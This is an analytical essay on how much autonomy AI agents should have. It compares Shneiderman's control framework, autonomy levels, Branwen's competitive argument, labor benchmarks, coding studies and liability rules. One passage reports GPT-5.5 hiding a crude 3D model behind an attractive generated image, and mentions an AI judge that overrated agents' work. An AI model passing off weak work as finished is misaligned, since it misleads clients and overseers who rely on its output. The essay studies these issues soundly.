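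Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so their five levels don't repeat the trade-off that Shneiderman rejects, even though the user loses control as autonomy rises. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every action. It could do nearly all the work while the user makes the important decisions, which is what Shneiderman means by high automation with high control. The levels are roughly his control axis reversed, with defined steps that his chart lacks.

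*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to 30 products available at the end of 2025. It placed chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Business agents were often at level 1 or 2 while someone set them up, but at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, when an event such as a new email could start them.

The levels describe a particular action or way of working better than a whole product, because a single product can span several levels. ChatGPT agent ranged from level 2 to level 4, and a user might not realize that a request in the same chat window would lead to actions with real consequences. Feng and colleagues placed OpenAI's Operator at level 2, although it also asked for the kind of approval that defines level 4.

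The levels also describe what users are allowed to do, not how well they do it. Feng and colleagues recognize that approvers may rubber-stamp requests, and that an agent that needs only a simple approval to make money may be about as risky as one that needs none. The levels don't account for whether actions can be undone, either. A level 5 agent that works on a disposable copy may leave its user with more control over the result than a level 4 agent that deletes live files after a careless click. Shneiderman's idea of control includes reversibility, so his chart can in principle represent this difference.

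Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy by first letting it work alone, then adding approvals, feedback and closer collaboration until it reaches a chosen success rate. This would measure how much help the agent needs rather than how much control its user has, because an agent that needs no help can still have a good stop button.

The five levels are more useful than Shneiderman's chart for describing current products, because they have definitions that different people can apply and they focus on specific controls. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had no documented way to stop the agent even though it could run by itself. Users of two of the five browser agents couldn't easily intervene until a task was finished.

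Shneiderman's chart is better for explaining why such differences matter. ChatGPT agent and Perplexity's browser, Comet, could both carry out tasks on websites. According to Staufer and colleagues, ChatGPT agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout, while Comet continued without asking. They relied mostly on public documentation and didn't test how well the controls worked. Still, the two companies gave users different amounts of control over similar work, so the level of automation alone didn't determine the level of control.

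## Whether agents need autonomy to compete

ChatGPT agent asked its user before making a payment, while Comet paid without asking. If users prefer the product that interrupts them less, a company that gives them more control may lose them to a rival that gives them less. Some people think this is almost inevitable.

### The argument that tools lose to agents

The writer Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, was answering a proposal to make AI safe by letting it only give information, while people approve and carry out every action. Holden Karnofsky, who popularized the idea, pointed to Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Branwen calls such software Tool AI. He expects it to lose to Agent AI, which acts for itself, and reasons as follows:

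1. People slow a system down, and in time they add more mistakes than they remove.
2. Systems that choose their own actions also learn better.
3. Markets and armies reward speed and ability.
4. So users will switch from tools to agents unless the agents are considerably worse.

The first premise relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In Branwen's example of high-frequency trading, if a human overseer causes half the delay in each decision, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however good its software gets.

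The user's share of the total time also grows as the agent gets faster. Suppose an agent works for an hour and its user spends another six minutes approving its actions, or 9% of the total. If a new model does the same work in six minutes, the user's approvals take up half the total time.

Branwen uses "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help, to show how people come to add mistakes. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among moves the computer suggested. By around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare openings.

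Chess fits the premise unusually well because the rules set the goal. A chess player contributes only skill, which adds nothing once the program plays better. The Lisbon traveler also contributes information about their preferences. An agent may search for flights far more skillfully than the traveler, but it still has to ask or guess whether they mind a stop in Madrid.

### Learning by acting

For the second premise, Branwen offers a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can match a tool by only answering questions, and it can do better where acting helps. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

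He also cites research on learners that choose their own examples. Suppose a program must find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 at which "no" turns into "yes". It needs on the order of a thousand random examples to get within 0.001. If it can pick each example, it can ask about the midpoint, discard half the scale and repeat, which takes about ten questions because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In a more famous case, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

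However, most of Branwen's examples are choices made during training or inside a calculation, such as which data to study or which part of a picture to examine. A company can let a model practice freely in a simulation and then sell it with an approval prompt before every payment. AlphaGo is no weaker when a person places its stones. The second premise is a good reason to give AI systems freedom while they learn, but a much weaker reason to let them act on customers' accounts without asking.

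Branwen's proof has a similar limit. It shows that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool, but an agent that can do everything a tool can do, and more, can also do more damage, so the proof doesn't show that a particular user is better off with the agent.

### What has happened since 2016

Branwen's prediction about the market has largely come true. Companies turned chatbots into agents within a few years, and almost every large AI developer now sells one. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the same explanation as Branwen, that companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

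His prediction about learning has had a more complicated history. The language models that made agents practical first learned by predicting text that people had written, which is how a Tool AI learns. But those models proved easy to use as agents. Branwen, who has updated the essay over the years, writes that one of his worries seemed mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 model, could imitate agents after this kind of training alone.

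None of this refutes Shneiderman, because a supertool can act, while a Tool AI only advises. Some supertools, such as Google Maps, do only advise, but an elevator moves and a phone camera focuses. Shneiderman can accept that software that acts will outcompete software that only advises, and still want users to be able to foresee, stop and undo what it does. Branwen's argument is a problem for supertools only if this control greatly reduces their speed or ability.

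On long tasks, stopping for a user's answers and approvals may not slow an agent much. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task in a test by the company Artificial Analysis. If a user spent three more minutes on each task answering questions and approving actions, that would be about 6% of the total time, and one person could in principle serve 16 such agents. The delay is much longer when no one is available to respond. If an agent asks a question at midnight and gets an answer at eight in the morning, a 45-minute task takes almost nine hours.

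Branwen accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, although he thinks "the pressure will always be there".

### Three meanings of "competitive"

People who say that autonomous agents are more competitive may mean any of three things:

- They complete more tasks. An agent that can book the Lisbon flight at 3 a.m. gets a seat that an agent waiting for approval would miss.
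- They produce more value for the user, after subtracting the price, the time spent checking and the cost of mistakes.
- They sell better. More people buy them or keep using them.

An agent may complete more tasks but leave its user with so much to check that it saves no time. A product may also sell well because it feels effortless, even though a slower one would have served its buyers better. Neither task-completion scores nor sales figures, then, measure how much value users get.

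### Freelance projects without a human

The most direct evidence on completed tasks comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the job and the professional's finished version. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

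An agent gets the brief and the files, and works without human help. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the majority judges the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time.

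In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Some failures were basic, such as corrupted files, drawings that looked like a child's, and an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The Center for AI Safety's 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports much better results with newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the score of the model Anthropic released in November 2026.

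| Agent | Automation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

Better models explain only part of the rise. For its update, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The second agent did part of a supervisor's job by sending work back. This matters for the argument about control because the agents improved partly through more supervision, though from software.

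An agent that can finish two in five of these projects by itself shows that unsupervised agents can do some commercial work. But the index doesn't show that the agent succeeds because it works alone, since there is no comparison group in which the same agent works with a client who can answer questions. The same model might do better with some human help.

The choice of projects also favors agents that work alone. Mazeika and colleagues made sure every brief contained enough information to do the job, and left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on tests like this one wouldn't mean AI can take over whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

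### What an unreliable success is worth

A client who gives such a project to an agent doesn't know whether it is one of the two in five. They have to check the result and hire a professional if it isn't good enough. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's work is acceptable, *F* the freelancer's price, *c* the cost of running the agent and *k* the cost of checking. Trying the agent first saves money on average if

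*p* × *F* > *c* + *k*

On the median project, priced at $200, the client saves money if the agent succeeds more than about 31% of the time. This assumes that the agent costs $50, the Center for AI Safety's usual limit per project, and that checking its work takes half an hour at $22 an hour, roughly what the freelancers earned. A success rate of 41.3% is high enough, but 15.8% is not. If the agent costs $150, the limit for Claude Fable 5, it would have to succeed about 81% of the time on a $200 project but only about 25% of the time on a project of average price.

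So the jump from 15.8% to 41.3% may mean that unaided agents now save money on many ordinary projects where they used to waste it. But the calculation leaves out the delay when an agent fails and assumes that the client always recognizes bad work. The index's evaluators needed only 11 minutes per project on average, but they could compare the agent's work with a professional's version.

Checking may be the hardest part to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. It gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human judges had found 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to supply a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture made from that model. It produced a crude model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture. A client who looked only at the picture would have been pleased.

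Results from real office work are also less impressive than the best benchmark scores. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested agents on jobs that the staff of Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In a later test of six models that included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

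Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements may be useless to someone who wants it finished but very useful to a colleague who can do the rest. At that level of quality, an agent whose work a person can easily correct could be more valuable than one that works longer alone.

### More code and few more releases

Programmers have used agents longer than most people, and two 2026 studies measured the effect on their output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the firm didn't later reverse a larger share of them, which is good evidence that the additional code was not simply bad. But developers can also double their pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

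The second study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan reported the findings in September 2026.

Amdahl's law is one explanation. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases came out 1.3 times as fast, coding would have made up about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest might include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it with customers. This is a rough illustration, since 180% is the highest figure and developers may also have written code they never meant to release.

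Branwen's supporters can take this as proof of the first premise. They can argue that slow human work is now the bottleneck, so companies should hand the remaining steps to agents too. But some of those steps test whether anyone wants the software. An agent that skipped them could release more programs without producing more value, and the flat downloads suggest that users didn't need more releases.

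### What users contribute

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the main decisions and recorded who made them. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and about 20% of those on how to do it.

The model also rated each user's knowledge of the task, rather than their general programming skill, based on signs such as how precise their instructions were and what they asked Claude to verify. For example, an accountant who has never written code can be an expert on what a bookkeeping script must do.

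| Measure | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by Claude per instruction | About 5 | About 12 (experts) |
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions that failed without producing code | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

"Verified" means the session contained firm evidence of success, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Success rates were compared between sessions of similar kind, value and date, with users from similar occupations.

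The experts got more work out of each instruction, perhaps because they could say exactly what they wanted and notice when the agent went wrong. They also succeeded more often, which suggests that users don't have to choose between directing an agent and letting it work. This fits Shneiderman's idea of high automation with high control, although the users' control came from their knowledge as much as from the interface.

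Most of the benefit came from knowing the subject reasonably well. Intermediate users did nearly as well as experts, so companies wouldn't need a specialist to direct every agent.

The study can't establish that expertise causes success. A model inferred both from the same transcripts, and users may look more expert when a session goes smoothly. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Anthropic also excluded sessions that ran without a user present, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity, so the figures don't show whether those sessions do worse.

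A comparison of the same agent with and without a human partner would be more convincing. Mozannar and colleagues' test of Magentic-UI came close to this, but the simulated user who helped most had notes on the solution. Like the Claude Code sessions, the test suggests that an agent does better with a partner who knows something the agent doesn't, but it provides less evidence about users who know only what they want.

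### What sells

Companies expect autonomy to sell. OpenAI markets ChatGPT Work for projects that take hours and Dots for continuous work. Anthropic advertises that Claude Fable 5.2 can work on loosely defined engineering projects for days and coordinate hundreds or even more than a thousand other agents. Users also delegate more work when they can, as the rise in automatic approval shows.

Yet Anthropic suggests that most customers start with a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, which it recommends for most everyday coding and office work. Opus 5.5 completes about half as many of the Remote Labor Index projects alone, but speed and price presumably matter too.

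Ordinary use is also far more interactive than the advertising suggests. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data from customers of the software company Jellyfish, found that Claude Code typically worked for only about a minute before a person stepped in again. Just one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than 94 minutes, and some of that was waiting for other programs. (Jellyfish also concludes that long-running agents are more productive, but it counted output per stretch of work instead of per hour. The longest stretches produced about 20 times as many saved changes as the shortest 90%, but may easily have taken more than 20 times as long.)

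These facts fit two explanations. Buyers may want agents that need no supervision, and use them only in short bursts because the agents aren't yet good enough. Or they may want help with work they still direct, and turn off approval prompts because the prompts are annoying and useless. If the second explanation is right, a company could win customers by making control easier, with fewer questions and better undo, instead of removing it. To find out which is right, a company would have to sell the same agent with different amounts of control and see which version customers kept.

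### The case against full autonomy

Even if autonomous agents do sell better, it doesn't follow that companies should build them. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people grow as users give up control. The researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, sort systems into five levels according to what the model decides:

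1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
3. The model chooses a tool and its inputs.
4. The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

They reject only the fifth level, which they call full autonomy, and prefer systems that keep some human control. They consider how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. Some, such as efficiency, could get better or worse. Privacy, safety and security get worse, because each extra system an agent can reach gives it more ways to do harm and gives attackers more to steal. Misplaced trust increases these risks, since people check less when a system is usually right.

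They end with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their planes before people found the error by comparing different warning systems. An automatic response would have started a nuclear war.

Whether the proposal would forbid coding agents depends on where the fifth level, full autonomy, begins. Claude Code routinely writes and runs new code, so by the list it would be fully autonomous, and the proposal would forbid one of the most popular kinds of agent. But Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would allow a coding agent in a sandbox that it can't leave. The second definition is more reasonable, since a program that can't reach anything valuable is fairly safe whether a person or an AI wrote it.

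"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" claimed in February 2025 that full autonomy has "no clear benefit". That claim has held up poorly, because agents have since done work that would have been impractical with a person approving each command. The paper's argument about risk doesn't depend on that claim. But the argument analyzes what could go wrong without measuring how often it does, so it supports caution about powerful systems more than it supports a particular limit.

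Their most useful point about competition is that other people bear some of the risks. If the Lisbon traveler's agent leaks a colleague's passport number, the colleague suffers, although they never chose the agent. Sales reflect what buyers want, and buyers have little reason to pay to protect others.

### Making control pay

Liability could give companies a reason to keep controls on their agents. Suppose an airline's agent makes a serious mistake in one refund out of a thousand, and having an employee approve each refund costs $1 and catches half of the mistakes. Approval saves the airline money only if a mistake costs it more than $2,000. If customers bear the loss, the airline will drop the approval. A software limit that costs one cent per refund and catches the same half would save the airline money once a mistake costs it more than $20. Liability would therefore encourage cheap, automatic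 controls at a much lower cost per mistake than it would take to justify employee approval.

Courts can already put such costs on the company. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot only gave advice and the sum was small, but the same reasoning would seem to apply to an agent that issues the refund itself.

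Stock trading, which Branwen uses to show why people can't stay in the loop, also provides the clearest example of a rule that rewards control. Since 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required brokers with direct access to stock markets to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed set limits or look like errors. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The Commission fined it $12 million the following year for inadequate controls.

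This rule lets software trade freely within limits that other software enforces. It doesn't require a person to approve each trade, which would make fast trading impossible. Every competitor has to pay for the same controls, so a firm can't legally win business by leaving them out. Knight's losses also show that a firm may neglect such controls even when its own money is at stake.

Buyers can set conditions too. Anthropic normally keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to monitor safety, but some companies' policies don't let it keep any. Anthropic is preparing a version that monitors data stored in the customer's own systems. Although these customers wanted privacy rather than control, large buyers could insist on enforced spending limits or independent logs in the same way.

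Insurers might encourage control by charging less to cover agents with such protections, but they would first need to know how much each protection reduces losses. Approval rates would be poor evidence of this, since people approve almost everything. Tests of whether limits hold and restores work would be better.

### Which tasks favor autonomy

An agent is most useful working alone when its work is easy to check, easy to undo and too long to watch. Translating a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check meets all three conditions. Claude Fable 5.2 did this for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Software checks every step, a failed attempt harms nobody, and 30 hours is too long for a person to watch.

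| Task | Checking the result | Undoing a mistake | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a proof into checkable code | Software does it | Delete the attempt | Let the agent run |
| Comparing 50 venues for a meeting | Look closely at the best few | Nothing to undo | Let the agent run, then choose |
| Designing a ring for a client | Needs a trained eye | Easy until someone makes the ring | Review drafts along the way |
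| Issuing small refunds | Compare with the records | Possible, but annoys customers | Let the agent act within enforced limits |
| Converting a live database | Hard to do completely | Backups lose recent work | Rehearse on a copy, then have an expert approve |
| Booking 40 flights | Quick, if you know the guests' wishes | Expensive | Have the agent prepare, and a person confirm |

Of the three features, length is the weakest reason for autonomy. Longer jobs take more time to supervise, but mistakes in them are no less harmful. A ten-hour job that could delete customers' records needs better containment rather than less control. A client also can't predict from length alone whether an agent will succeed. The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index found that success didn't fall as projects took people longer, unlike in METR's programming tests. Current models could do some digital art that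 takes a person hours, but failed to transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

How easy an agent's work is to check depends on the user as well as the task. A programmer can let an agent rewrite a function and judge the result in minutes, but a shop owner who asks for the same function may only be able to see whether the page loads. The shop owner would do better with an agent that offers tests they can understand, or with a programmer to review the result.

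Most jobs combine work an agent can do alone with decisions a person should approve. For the meeting in Lisbon, the agent can spend a night comparing venues unsupervised, but someone at the company should approve its choice before it pays the deposit.
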